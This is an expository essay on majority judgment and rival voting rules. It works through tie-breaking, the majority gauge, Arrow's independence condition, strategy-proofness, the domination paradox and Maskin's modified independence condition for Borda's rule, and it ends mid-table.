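# Majority judgment: preference intensity, independence conditions and strategy-proofness

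## How majority judgment turns grades into a ranking

Majority judgment uses grades to elect a winner or rank all the candidates. Each voter grades every candidate on a common verbal scale, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed the method in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007).

Balinski and Laraki claim that majority judgment registers how strongly voters feel, ranks any two candidates without regard to the others, and resists dishonest voting better than rival methods. All three claims depend on the details of how the grades are counted.

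### The ballot

On the day of the first round of the 2007 French presidential election, voters in three precincts of Orsay, a town near Paris, could try majority judgment after casting their official vote. *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) reproduces the ballot. It listed the twelve candidates under the words "I judge, in conscience, that this candidate would be", and voters ticked one of six columns for each candidate: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor or to Reject. Apart from to Reject, these are the grades that French schoolchildren receive, so the voters already shared the vocabulary. A voter may give several candidates the same grade, and a third of the Orsay participants named no single favourite.

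The scale can be longer or shorter. The six grades can be labeled 5 down to 0 for brevity, but these labels only mark the order and are not added up.

### The majority grade

A candidate's majority grade is the median of the grades voters give that candidate. In an example from de Swart's *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, five voters grade a candidate Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable and Poor, so the majority grade is Good. It is called the majority grade because three of the five voters think the candidate deserves at least Good, and three think the candidate deserves at most Good.

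With an even number of voters, there are two middle grades, and the majority grade is the lower one. Suppose a sixth voter joins the five. If that voter gives Excellent, the middle grades are Very Good and Good, and the candidate stays at Good. If that voter gives Reject, the middle grades are Good and Acceptable, and the candidate drops to Acceptable. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki give two reasons for taking the lower grade. The first is that a high grade should need an absolute majority behind it. The second is that the lower grade favours candidates on whom the judges agree: if two judges give one skater 10.9 and 9.8 and another 10.5 and 10.2, the second skater comes out ahead, 10.2 to 9.8.

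A real jury of six shows the whole procedure. In 2015 a computer science laboratory at Université Paris-Dauphine had to rank six students who wanted doctoral fellowships, and its jury used a five-grade scale. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, report how many judges gave each grade:

| Student | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Passable | Insufficient | Majority grade |
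|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Excellent |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Very Good |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Very Good |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Good |
| E | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Good |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Passable |

A comes first and F last. B and C share a majority grade, and so do D and E.

### Breaking ties with the majority value

Majority judgment breaks a tie between two candidates with the same majority grade by removing one copy of that grade from each candidate's list and comparing the majority grades of the remaining lists. If the candidates still tie, it repeats the step. A candidate's majority value is the full sequence of grades this process produces for that candidate.

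A candidate with the grades 9, 7, 6, 5 and 2 has a median grade of 6. Removing the 6 leaves 9, 7, 5 and 2, whose lower middle grade is 5. Removing the 5 leaves 9, 7 and 2, whose median is 7. Removing the 7 leaves 9 and 2, and the lower grade, 2, comes before the 9. The majority value is therefore 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. The sequence starts at the median and works outwards, alternating between the next grade below and the next grade above.

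Majority judgment compares majority values like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ. A rival with the grades 9, 8, 6, 4 and 4 has the majority value 6, 4, 8, 4, 9. The winner's majority value also starts with 6, but its second grade is 5, which is higher than the rival's 4. The rival therefore loses, even though its grades add up to 31 and the winner's to only 29.

Students B and C remain tied for two rounds. After we remove one Very Good from each list, the middle of the remaining five grades is still Very Good for both. After we remove a second, B has Excellent, Very Good, Very Good and Good, while C has Excellent, Excellent, Good and Passable. The lower middle grade is now Very Good for B and Good for C, so B takes second place even though C has more Excellents. Students D and E remain tied because they have the same number of each grade, which is the only way two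 candidates can stay tied. It doesn't matter that different judges gave them those grades.

### The majority gauge for large electorates

Striking grades one at a time is tedious with a million ballots. A shortcut, the majority gauge, uses the candidate's majority grade, the share *p* of voters who gave a higher grade, and the share *q* who gave a lower one. The majority grade gets a plus sign if *p* is larger than *q*, and a minus sign otherwise.

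Suppose A and B both have the majority grade Good. A has 45% of its grades above Good and 30% below, while B has 35% above and 40% below. A is therefore Good+ and B is Good−, so A ranks higher. When two candidates have the same majority grade and sign, the largest of their four shares decides the order. The candidate with that share ranks higher if the share is above the majority grade and lower if it is below. This rule also puts A ahead of B, since the largest share is the 45% who graded A above Good.

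The shortcut works because it shows where the striking-out would end. When A's grades are lined up from best to worst, the Goods run from 45% to 70%. Striking out median grades removes Goods from the 50% mark outwards, equally fast in both directions, so A's Goods run out on the upper side after 5 percentage points. B's Goods run from 35% to 60%, so they run out on the lower side, after 10 points. A's majority value therefore reaches a grade above Good while B's is still at Good. Whenever the gauge separates two candidates, it agrees with the majority value. Balinski and Laraki report that the gauge was enough in every use with about 20 voters or more and a scale of about six grades.

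They also give figures from a poll of April 2011, a year before a French presidential election. The polling firm OpinionWay had 991 registered voters grade twelve candidates on seven grades, with Outstanding added at the top. Four of the results:

| Candidate | Above majority grade | Majority grade | Below majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martine Aubry | 38.0% | Good− | 49.3% |
| Jean-Louis Borloo | 46.0% | Acceptable+ | 34.4% |
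| Nicolas Sarkozy | 46.9% | Poor+ | 41.3% |
| Jean-Pierre Chevènement | 43.1% | Poor+ | 32.2% |

Aubry beats Borloo because Good beats Acceptable, whatever the signs. Sarkozy beats Chevènement because his 46.9% is the largest of their four shares. More of the sample rejected Sarkozy outright (41.3%) than Chevènement (32.2%), but this does not affect their order. A tie-break that subtracted the lower share from the upper one would put Chevènement ahead.

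### Where the method came from

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1820 that voters might give each candidate points on a continuous scale instead of ranking them, though he did not propose taking the median of those points. According to Balinski and Laraki, he used the points only to derive a rule for ranked ballots, now named after Borda, and then rejected that rule because voters could manipulate it so easily.

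The use of the median comes from the English statistician Francis Galton. In *One Vote, One Value*, a letter to *Nature*, Galton (1907) considered groups that must settle on a sum of money, such as a jury assessing damages. He objected that the average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", because one absurdly high figure drags the result upwards. In another letter, Galton (1907) insisted that the verdict must be the median estimate, since a majority of voters would consider any higher figure too high and any lower figure too low. For an even number of voters, he took the mean of the two middle values, which Balinski and Laraki regard as his one mistake.

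Sports juries have also used medians, but of places rather than grades. Until 1998 the International Skating Union ranked figure skaters by the median of the places the judges gave them, and a skater's place depends on who else is competing. At the 1997 European men's championship, Viacheslav Zagorodniuk was second and Philippe Candeloro third, but they swapped places after another skater performed and finished sixth. The outcry led the union to change its rules.

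Balinski and Laraki first tried median grades on wine. At a competition near Bordeaux in June 2006, 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, tasted 1,247 wines and graded them on a five-word scale from Excellent to Mediocre. An early evaluation found that the majority grade sorted the wines well, but 97% of the grades fell on three of the five levels, and the evaluator wanted a longer scale. The 2007 paper and the Orsay experiment followed within a year. Balinski and Laraki developed the full theory in their 2010 book, *Majority Judgment*, whose abstract describes the method as "proven superior to all known methods".

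### The rules it competes with

Score voting also uses grades, but the grades are numbers, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. Its supporters often call it range voting, and one well-known version uses a scale from 0 to 100.

Approval voting has only two grades. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. When its ballot has only two grades, majority judgment produces the same ranking as approval voting.

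Borda's rule, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1784, starts from rankings. On each ballot, a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below them, and the candidate with the most points wins.

Majority rule compares candidates two at a time and puts ahead the one whom more voters prefer. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, held that a candidate who beats every other in such comparisons should win the election, and theorists call that candidate the Condorcet winner. There may be none. Balinski and Laraki reproduce one of Condorcet's own examples, with 60 voters:

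| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 23 |
| B | C | A | 17 |
| B | A | C | 2 |
| C | B | A | 8 |
| C | A | B | 10 |

A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda's rule ranks B first with 69 points, A second with 58 and C third with 53.

### Arrow's theorem, independence and strategy-proofness

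Borda's ranking in this example also has a weakness. If C withdraws, A beats B by 33 to 27, so the order of A and B depends on whether C is standing. This violates variable-agenda independence, which requires that adding or removing other candidates not change how A and B rank.

If all three candidates stay and the 23 voters in the top row move C from last place to second, B loses 23 points and falls to 46, behind A's 58, even though no voter has changed sides between A and B. Fixed-agenda independence rules this out as well. When two sets of ballots have the same candidates and agree about A and B, the voting method must rank A and B the same way for both.

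Majority rule passes the fixed-agenda test, since it looks only at how voters order the two candidates, but it can fail to produce a ranking at all. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist, proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule for ranked ballots escapes the difficulty. Take any rule that turns voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit. Arrow's theorem is that such a rule cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

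- if every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B;
- no single voter dictates the result regardless of everyone else;
- the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

The theorem does not apply to majority judgment because the ballots contain grades, not just rankings. Balinski and Laraki conclude from this that a collective decision cannot be consistent without a common language of grades.

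Arrow's theorem does not address strategic voting. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that no ranked-ballot rule is strategy-proof if it picks one winner from three or more candidates, always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first, and has no dictator.

### Three disputed questions

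A voter who grades A Excellent and B Poor gives more information than one who only ranks A over B, but some of that information may not affect the result. If A's majority grade is Good, a voter who raises A from Very Good to Excellent changes neither the majority grade nor the gauge, whereas under score voting the same change adds to A's total. Balinski and Laraki do not see this as a loss, because in their view a grade measures merit and has "strictly nothing to do with a utility", which is the economist's term for how much a person wants an outcome. People who take preference intensity to mean the strength of a desire, or the size of the gap between two candidates, have reason to judge the method differently.

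Once the ballots are cast, removing C cannot change the order of A and B, because each candidate's majority grade depends only on that candidate's own grades. But two electorates can order A and B identically, voter by voter, and still get opposite results because they grade differently. Majority judgment therefore ranks A and B independently of other candidates' grades, but it does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition, which requires the result between A and B to depend only on how each voter orders them. Voters might also have graded A and B differently if C had never stood. Balinski and Laraki assume that they would not, because a grade on an absolute scale depends only on the candidate who receives it.

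Whether majority judgment is strategy-proof depends on what voters want. Balinski and Laraki grant that some voters care about the grade each candidate ends up with, others about the order of finish, and others only about who wins. A voter who wants A's final grade to be as close as possible to Good can do no better under majority judgment than to grade A "Good". A voter who only wants A to finish above B may do better by grading A "Excellent" and B "to Reject", whatever the voter thinks of them. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method of ranking by grades is fully proof against voters of that sort, so their claim that majority judgment resists strategic voting better than other methods depends on how many such voters there are and how often they can change a result.

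## The case for majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki begin by arguing that voters should record on the ballot what they think of each candidate, and that a ranking records this poorly. The choice of the median comes later and requires separate arguments.

### Why grades instead of rankings

Voters who all rank A above B may have quite different opinions of the two candidates. In an example from de Swart, one voter thinks A is good and B slightly less good, a second thinks A is excellent and B bad, and a third thinks A is bad and B even worse. These opinions look the same on a ranked ballot. The third voter cannot reject both candidates, because one must come first, and a voter who admires two candidates equally must put one second unless the rules allow ties. Grades let voters express all of these opinions. They also show each voter's ranking if the scale has enough levels to separate candidates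 the voter sees as different.

Ranking also ties a voter's opinions of different candidates together. A voter who comes to think better of C and moves C up the list must move someone else down, even though the voter thinks no worse of that person. With grades, the voter can raise C's grade without changing anyone else's. When only one candidate stands, as in some elections to the US Congress, a ranking contains no information, but a majority grade of Good or Poor still shows how voters judge the candidate.

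Balinski and Laraki use the French presidential election of 2002 to show how little comparisons between candidates can measure. Jacques Chirac, the sitting president, won 19.9% of the vote in the first round and then 82% in the run-off against the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. Left-wing voters who were delighted to see Chirac beat Le Pen would have been dismayed to see him beat the Socialist, Lionel Jospin. Their satisfaction depended on his opponent, but Balinski and Laraki think most of them would have graded Chirac Fair or Poor whoever he faced. In this sense, a grade expresses a voter's judgment of a candidate's merit rather than satisfaction with the result.

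Ranking a long list is also hard. Australian voters must rank every candidate for the House of Representatives, and the parties hand out cards showing how to do it. In Senate elections, where up to sixty candidates may stand, about 90% of voters tick a party's box instead. Even when figure-skating rules used rankings, judges gave number grades, and officials worked out each judge's ranking from those.

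### Why the median instead of the average

Score voting also collects grades, so the arguments above support it equally well. But it then adds the grades up, and Balinski and Laraki object to that.

Adding scores makes sense on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where a one-unit step represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. Diving scores do not form an interval scale, because going from 9 to 9½ is much harder than going from 4½ to 5. Verbal grades are only ordinal, because everyone agrees that Excellent is above Very Good but nobody has defined the distance between them.

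Suppose three voters grade A Excellent, Poor and Poor, and all three grade B Acceptable. If the six grades are worth 5 down to 0 points, A wins on total points by 7 to 6. If Acceptable is worth 3 instead of 2, and Good rises to 3½ to stay above it, B wins by 9 to 7, although no voter has changed a grade. A's median grade is Poor and B's is Acceptable under either set of numbers, so majority judgment elects B both times.

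Grades can be given numbers that form an interval scale. Denmark's five passing grades are worth 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12 points, and the system expects 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of passing students to earn them. If we cut the range from 2 to 12 halfway between neighbouring grades, the pieces have lengths of 1, 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 1, in proportion to the expected numbers of students. Each point on the scale therefore covers the same share of students. But Balinski and Laraki show that no set of numbers would have this property if 42% of students earned the middle grade and 19% earned each of the grades next to it. They conclude that methods based on adding or averaging are best avoided. The Danish test, however, defines equal steps by how many people reach each level, which need not match how large a voter feels the gap between Good and Excellent to be.

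The ordinal argument rules out the average, but it leaves alternatives to the median. An order function returns the k-th highest grade for some fixed k, such as the highest, lowest or middle grade, so it depends only on the order of the grades. Balinski and Laraki cite a theorem that the only monotone methods unaffected by renumbering the grades in the same order are those that compare candidates by one order function, then by a second if the first leaves a tie, and so on. Majority judgment starts from the middle grade. A rule that starts from the lowest grade, and so favours the candidate whose lowest grade is highest, is also unaffected by renumbering.

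### The domination paradox

The next argument is aimed at majority rule. Three voters grade two candidates from 5 (Excellent) to 0 (Reject):

| | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 1 | A |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 4 | B |

Majority rule elects B by two votes to one. Sorted from best to worst, A's grades are 5, 3 and 1, and B's are 4, 2 and 1. One candidate dominates another when its sorted grades are at least as high at every place and higher at one or more. A dominates B because its best and middle grades are higher and its worst grade is equal. Majority judgment elects A, whose median grade is 3, over B, whose median grade is 2.

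Majority rule can elect a candidate whom another dominates. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox and consider it "clearly unacceptable". It can happen because majority rule counts every preference equally, regardless of strength. Voters 2 and 3, who each prefer B by one step, therefore outvote voter 1, who prefers A by four.

Balinski and Laraki's large-scale example comes from a poll that OpinionWay conducted just before the French presidential election of 2012, using seven grades from Outstanding to Reject. The grades of François Hollande, the Socialist candidate, dominated those of the sitting president, Nicolas Sarkozy. For instance, 45% of voters graded Hollande Very Good or better, against 38% for Sarkozy, and 14% graded Hollande Reject, against 32% for Sarkozy. They then show that the same grade totals could have come from an electorate in which 60% graded Sarkozy slightly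 above Hollande and only 26% put Hollande ahead.

That electorate is hypothetical. On the actual ballots, 47.3% of voters graded Hollande higher and 40.3% graded Sarkozy higher, so majority rule and domination agreed, and Hollande won the real run-off with 51.6%. In *Majority Measures*, an earlier version of the argument, Balinski and Laraki (2015) themselves call a similar arrangement of the grades "unrealistic". To estimate how often the paradox might arise, they take a three-grade example where A dominates B and no voter grades the two equally. Treating every arrangement of the grades as equally likely, they find that majority rule elects B 5 times in 12. Real voters' grades for two rivals are not paired at random, so this figure shows only that the paradox does not require a very unusual electorate.

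Domination is an argument for graded methods over majority rule, but not for the median over the average. Score voting also elects A in the three-voter example, by 9 points to 7, and can never rank a dominated candidate first. The paradox also depends on treating grades from different voters as interchangeable, since saying that A's middle grade is higher than B's means comparing voter 3's opinion of A with voter 2's opinion of B. A defender of majority rule can answer that two of the three voters still prefer B.

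### Dahl's intensity problem

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether a voting rule could stop an apathetic majority from overriding a minority that cares much more. He suggested measuring how strongly people hold their preferences on an ordinal scale, based on what they say about their feelings, but did not propose a voting rule.

Balinski and Laraki find three faults in the way Dahl set up the problem:

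- Dahl measured how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, which gives no way to handle three or more options. Balinski and Laraki attach a grade to each option instead.
- Dahl did not say how large the minority has to be, although a handful of enthusiasts should presumably not defeat everyone else.
- Dahl did not notice that majority rule can elect a dominated candidate.

They illustrate the second point with three groups of voters and a scale of three grades, 2, 1 and 0. The first group gives A a 2 and B a 1, and the second gives A a 1 and B a 0, so both prefer A by one grade. The third group, an intense minority, gives A a 0 and B a 2. If the minority is larger than each of the other groups, B's grades dominate A's and B wins. If it is smaller than each of them, A's dominate and A wins.

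Balinski and Laraki say that the cases in between can go either way, but under the majority gauge A wins all of them except exact ties. Suppose the three groups make up 20%, 42% and 38% of the electorate. Both candidates then have a majority grade of 1. Of the four shares of voters who graded A or B above or below 1, the largest is the 42% who gave B a 0, so A wins. Score voting would elect B, with 96 points per hundred voters to A's 82. Majority judgment therefore gives an intense minority some protection, but less than score voting does.

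In another of Balinski and Laraki's examples, an apathetic majority defeats an intense minority under majority judgment. Three voters grade A Excellent and B Poor, while four grade A Acceptable and B Good. The three care a great deal and the four only slightly, which Balinski and Laraki say seems typical of what Dahl had in mind. B wins because its majority grade is Good and A's is Acceptable. If the grades were instead scored from 5 for Excellent down to 0 and added up, A would win by 23 points to 15.

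Strong feeling affects the result only through the level of a grade, and only if that level changes a median or settles a tie. In the three-voter example, voter 1 graded A 5 and B 1. If the voter had instead graded them 5 and 0, or 3 and 2, the majority grades would still be 3 for A and 2 for B, so a gap of one step has the same effect here as a gap of five. But if voter 1 had graded A 1 and B 0, a one-step gap lower on the scale, A's majority grade would have been 1, and B would have won with a 2.

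### May's axioms, with grades

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method for two candidates that meets a short list of conditions. Economists often cite the theorem as the best argument for majority rule. Balinski and Laraki keep May's conditions, change what voters write on the ballot, and add two conditions for elections with more candidates:

| Condition | May, two candidates | Balinski and Laraki, any number |
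|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Each voter prefers one candidate or is indifferent | Each voter grades every candidate |
| Unrestricted domain | Voters may hold any opinions | The same |
| Anonymity | Swapping voters' names changes nothing | The same |
| Neutrality | Swapping candidates' names swaps their places | The same |
| Monotonicity | If A wins or ties and a voter shifts towards A, A wins | If A ranks above or level with B and a voter raises A's grade, A ranks above B |
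| Completeness | One candidate wins or they tie | The same for every pair |
| Transitivity | Not needed | If A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C |
| Variable-agenda independence | Not needed | Adding or removing other candidates does not change how A and B rank |

No method that uses ranked ballots can meet every condition on the list when there are three or more candidates. Independence and May's theorem together require majority rule on every pair, which can produce a cycle. Infinitely many methods that use graded ballots meet all the conditions, including majority judgment and every version of score voting.

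All these methods depend only on how many of each grade a candidate receives, not on who gave them, and the rest of the argument relies on this property. To prove it, suppose we add a candidate A′ with the same grades as candidate A, except that two voters' grades are swapped. If those two voters exchange ballots, A and A′ exchange lists of grades. By anonymity the ranking of A and A′ must stay the same, and by neutrality it must reverse, so they tie. Further swaps can turn A's list into any other arrangement of the same grades, and by transitivity A ties with a candidate who has any such arrangement.

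Respect for domination follows. If A dominates B, we can raise B's sorted grades one at a time until they match A's. By monotonicity, each step improves B's position. B ends up tied with A, so it must have started below A.

### Agreement with majority rule on polarized pairs

To choose among these methods, Balinski and Laraki ask when majority rule can be trusted. They say it works when the electorate is split between two candidates and no consensus is possible, much as when a jury must choose between guilty and not guilty. They call two candidates polarized when no voter grades both of them higher than some other voter does. If we order the voters from the one who grades A highest to the one who grades A lowest, B's grades never fall from one voter to the next. The two candidates in the three-voter example are not polarized, because voter 3 grades both of them higher than voter 2 does.

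On a polarized pair, majority rule never elects a dominated candidate. Voters choosing between two candidates also have no reason to misreport their preferences, and Balinski and Laraki think polarized voters are the most tempted to exaggerate. They therefore want a graded method to agree with majority rule on polarized pairs whenever neither method produces a tie. They prove that among the methods meeting their conditions, only the majority gauge agrees with majority rule in this way. Because the gauge and the full majority judgment ranking almost always coincide in a large electorate, this result effectively characterizes majority judgment.

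The proof first rearranges the ballots to pair A's best grade with B's worst, A's second best with B's second worst, and so on. This doesn't change how the method ranks A and B, because only the tally of grades matters. The pair is now polarized, so the method must rank A and B as majority rule would on the rearranged ballots. In the three-voter example, the rearranged pairs are (5,1), (3,2) and (1,4). Two of the three now favour A, and majority judgment does elect A.

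This procedure always gives the same answer as the gauge. Along the line of rearranged ballots, A's grades fall while B's rise, so they are equal along at most one stretch. Everyone to the left of it prefers A and everyone to the right prefers B. The voter in the middle of the line gives each candidate that candidate's median grade. If more than half the voters prefer A, the middle voter is one of them, so A has the higher majority grade.

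If neither side has more than half the voters, the middle voter is in the stretch where the grades are equal, so the candidates share a majority grade. The voters just to the left of this stretch must either grade A above the majority grade or grade B below it, since otherwise they would belong to the stretch. Everyone further left does the same. The share of voters who prefer A is therefore the larger of two shares in the gauge, the share above A's majority grade and the share below B's. Likewise, the share who prefer B is the larger of the share above B's majority grade and the share below A's. The candidate preferred by more voters can therefore be found from the largest of these four shares, which is how the gauge breaks ties.

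Other ways of breaking ties between medians, such as subtracting the lower share from the upper one, do not always agree with majority rule on polarized pairs. Score voting does not either, as Balinski and Laraki show using the 2012 poll results for Philippe Poutou of the far left and Marine Le Pen of the far right. On the rearranged ballots, majority rule puts Poutou ahead by 47.6% to 46.1%, and majority judgment also ranks him above her. Score voting, with the seven grades worth 6 down to 0 points, puts Le Pen ahead with 173 points per hundred voters to Poutou's 102.

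The example is weaker on the voters' real ballots, where 42.5% graded Le Pen above Poutou and 30.3% graded Poutou above Le Pen. Majority judgment ranks Poutou higher, whereas majority rule and score voting would both have ranked Le Pen higher. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that completely polarized pairs are rare, so for most pairs the theorem guarantees agreement with a majority that exists only after the rearrangement. Readers who already accept that it does not matter who gave which grade have reason to find this persuasive, but supporters of majority rule reject that assumption.

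The theorem also limits how far majority judgment can answer Dahl, who wanted a minority veto in cases of "severe asymmetrical disagreement". Balinski and Laraki suggested in 2015 that this phrase meant polarization, and they claimed to have solved the problem. But when a pair is polarized, the majority's choice wins under majority judgment, so the minority has no veto. By 2017 Balinski and Laraki claimed only that an intense minority "sometimes defeats an apathetic majority", which can happen under majority judgment only when the pair is not polarized.

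### Do voters mean the same thing by "Good"?

Domination, the median and the rearranged ballots all involve comparing one voter's grades with another's. These comparisons are valid only if voters give the words used as grades the same meaning.

Suppose voter 2 in the three-voter example is a harsh grader, whose Poor and Acceptable mean what the others call Good and Very Good. On the others' scale, voter 2's grades would be 3 for A and 4 for B, instead of 1 and 2. A's grades would then be 5, 3 and 3, and B's would be 4, 4 and 1. Neither candidate would dominate the other, and majority judgment would elect B, with a median grade of 4 to A's 3, even though no voter had changed their mind about either candidate.

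Several reviewers doubted that voters could share a scale as expert judges do. Balinski and Laraki quote the mathematician and legal scholar Paul Edelman, who imagined two voters who agree on every fact about a politician, including the politician's position on abortion. One voter supports abortion rights and grades the politician Excellent, while the other opposes them and chooses Reject. Edelman asked in what sense such grades could be objective. The political scientist Steven Brams expected many voters to give their favourites the top grade and the most serious rivals the bottom one, regardless of what the grades meant.

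Balinski and Laraki reply to Edelman that experts disagree just as widely. At a 1976 wine tasting in Paris, eleven well-known connoisseurs gave one wine grades ranging from 2 to 17 out of 20. If grades are opinions, a voter may base them on abortion policy or even on glamour. Their reply is a fair answer to the worry about objectivity, because two people can mean the same thing by "Excellent" and disagree about who deserves it. It does not solve the problem of harsh graders, because a low grade on a ballot could reflect either a low opinion or a strict standard. Balinski and Laraki accept that some voters will be more severe than others, and say the method should respect these differences as part of the voters' opinions.

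They also argue that other ballots are worse. Two grades of Excellent have more in common than two first places, since one voter may adore a candidate and another barely tolerate him, yet both rank him first. Approval ballots often include no question, so voters have to supply their own. The choice of question matters a great deal. In French polls from March 2007, 60% of respondents thought the centrist François Bayrou would make a good president, but only 28% personally wished him to win. With majority judgment, every voter answers the same question. This argument is strong against approval voting and against Borda's rule, which adds up places from different voters' lists. It is weaker against majority rule, which needs only each voter's own order of the two candidates.

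The direct evidence comes from the Orsay experiment, where voters in the three precincts used the grades at almost the same rates. Across the twelve candidates, the average ballot in each precinct had 0.7 Excellents, 1.2 to 1.4 Very Goods, and 4.3 to 4.7 Rejects. Balinski and Laraki take this as support for a shared understanding of the words. These averages suggest that no precinct was much stricter than another, but they cannot show that individual voters mean the same thing by each grade, because each precinct could contain the same mixture of harsh and lenient graders.

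The economist Marc Fleurbaey raised the more theoretical objection that the grading model is formally identical to one in which different people's utilities can be compared. Economists have long disputed whether such comparisons are possible. Balinski and Laraki answer with their distinction between merit and utility. This distinction changes what the grades describe, but pooling them still requires assuming that one voter's Good matches another's.

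Choosing the number of grades is a further difficulty. The theorem about polarized pairs assumes that voters give two candidates the same grade only if they are indifferent between them, which requires many grades, but there must be few grades for voters to understand them in the same way. Balinski and Laraki recommend five to seven, partly because the psychologist George Miller found in 1956 that people can reliably tell apart only about seven levels of a single quality. The choice can affect who wins. Balinski and Laraki prove that under any method meeting their conditions, merging two neighbouring grades can reverse the order of two candidates unless one dominates the other.

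Edelman conceded that routine grading by voters might help. In a passage de Swart quotes, he suggested that "a language and culture will develop that will reinforce objective behavior". Balinski and Laraki would give such a language time to form by making the scale, like a clause of the constitution, hard for later governments to change.

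## The case for adding up how strongly voters feel

Under majority judgment, voters can express strong feeling only through how high or low they grade a candidate. Supporters of a rival tradition measure it by how much better a voter thinks one candidate is than another. They argue that if one voter thinks A is far better than B and another thinks B is slightly better than A, the first voter's preference should count for more, so a voting method should add up these gaps on each side and compare the totals. Borda's rule estimates the gaps from rankings, while in score voting the voters state them.

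### What Arrow's condition leaves out

Arrow's version of fixed-agenda independence lets the order of A and B depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. The American economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this is too strict, because it prevents any method from responding to how strongly voters feel. The argument uses two electorates that differ only in where some voters rank C:

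| | 45% of voters | 55% of voters | Borda points per hundred voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate | A, C, B | B, A, C | A 145, B 110, C 45 |
| Second electorate | A, B, C | B, A, C | B 155, A 145, C 0 |

Borda's rule puts A first in one electorate and B first in the other, although every voter ranks A and B in the same order in both. Arrow's condition forbids this, but Maskin thinks it is reasonable. In the first electorate, 45% of voters put C between A and B, which suggests that they see a wide gap between the two. In the second, those voters no longer put C between A and B, so their rankings don't provide that evidence.

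The inference holds on average if we know nothing that distinguishes the three candidates. Suppose a voter's utilities for them are 10, 6 and 0, in an unknown order, and the voter prefers A to B. The gap between A and B is 10 if C lies between them, 4 if C lies below both, and 6 if C lies above both. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap between first and last is the largest, so the expected gap between A and B is larger when the voter ranks C between them. Maskin adds that rankings support no other inference of this kind. For instance, we cannot tell whether the gap is larger when C is above both candidates or below both.

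An individual voter may still rank A, C and B in that order while finding them almost equal. The assumption that we cannot tell the candidates apart is also most plausible before anyone knows who will stand. Maskin relies on this, since a society usually chooses its voting method well before using it.

### Modified independence

Maskin replaces Arrow's condition with modified independence, or MIIA. Take two sets of ranked ballots with the same candidates, and suppose that for every voter:

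- the order of A and B is the same in both sets;
- the number of other candidates ranked between A and B is the same in both sets.

The method must then rank A and B the same way in both. Arrow's condition requires this whenever the first requirement holds, so it is stricter.

Equivalently, MIIA lets the collective order of A and B depend only on how many places apart each voter ranks them, and in which direction. Moving C out from between A and B on 45% of the ballots cuts A's lead on those ballots from two places to one, so MIIA allows the collective order of A and B to change. Borda's rule meets the condition because each ballot that ranks one candidate n places above another adds n points to that candidate's lead.

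*A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin, 2020) gives an earlier version of the condition, which requires the same candidates, not just the same number, to lie between A and B. The two versions are identical with three candidates, but with four or more the earlier one is weaker because it lets a method treat a gap containing C differently from a gap containing D.

### Why vote-splitting stays excluded

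In Maskin's view, the best reason for Arrow's condition is that it prevents vote-splitting, where two similar candidates divide their supporters and a less popular rival wins. An example loosely modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries shows how this happens:

| 40% of voters | 25% of voters | 35% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Rubio | Kasich |
| Kasich | Kasich | Trump |
| Rubio | Trump | Rubio |

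Under plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first places, Trump wins with 40%, even though 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. Rubio is a spoiler for Kasich, because Kasich would win with 60% if the middle group moved Rubio from first place to last.

MIIA rules this out. No voter ever ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich, so their order must stay the same when he moves from above both to below both. Borda's rule puts Kasich 20 points ahead of Trump per hundred voters in both cases. A two-round run-off fails MIIA if we swap the sizes of the second and third groups. Kasich then has 25% of first places and misses the run-off, which Trump wins against Rubio. With Rubio last on every ballot, Kasich would win outright in the first round.

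Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the order of two others by moving from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some. This definition leaves out candidates who move into the middle. Suppose 60% of voters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, A, C. Borda's rule elects A, with 160 points per hundred voters to B's 140. Now C adopts B's platform, and B's supporters move C up to second place, so they now rank B, C, A. A falls to 120 points and B wins, although 60% of voters still prefer A to B.

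C has helped B, the candidate it resembles, rather than splitting B's vote. MIIA permits this result because C now lies between B and A on 40% of the ballots. But C lies there only because it resembles B, so its position is not evidence of how strongly those voters prefer B to A. A party could exploit this by running several near-identical candidates.

### The theorem that singles out Borda's rule

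Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only method that meets MIIA and six other conditions. The theorem treats the electorate as a continuum, so that only the share of voters with each ranking matters, and it does not allow voters to rank candidates equal. None of the conditions is redundant, because for each one there is a method that fails it and meets all the others:

| Condition | Requirement | Method that fails only this condition |
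|---|---|---|
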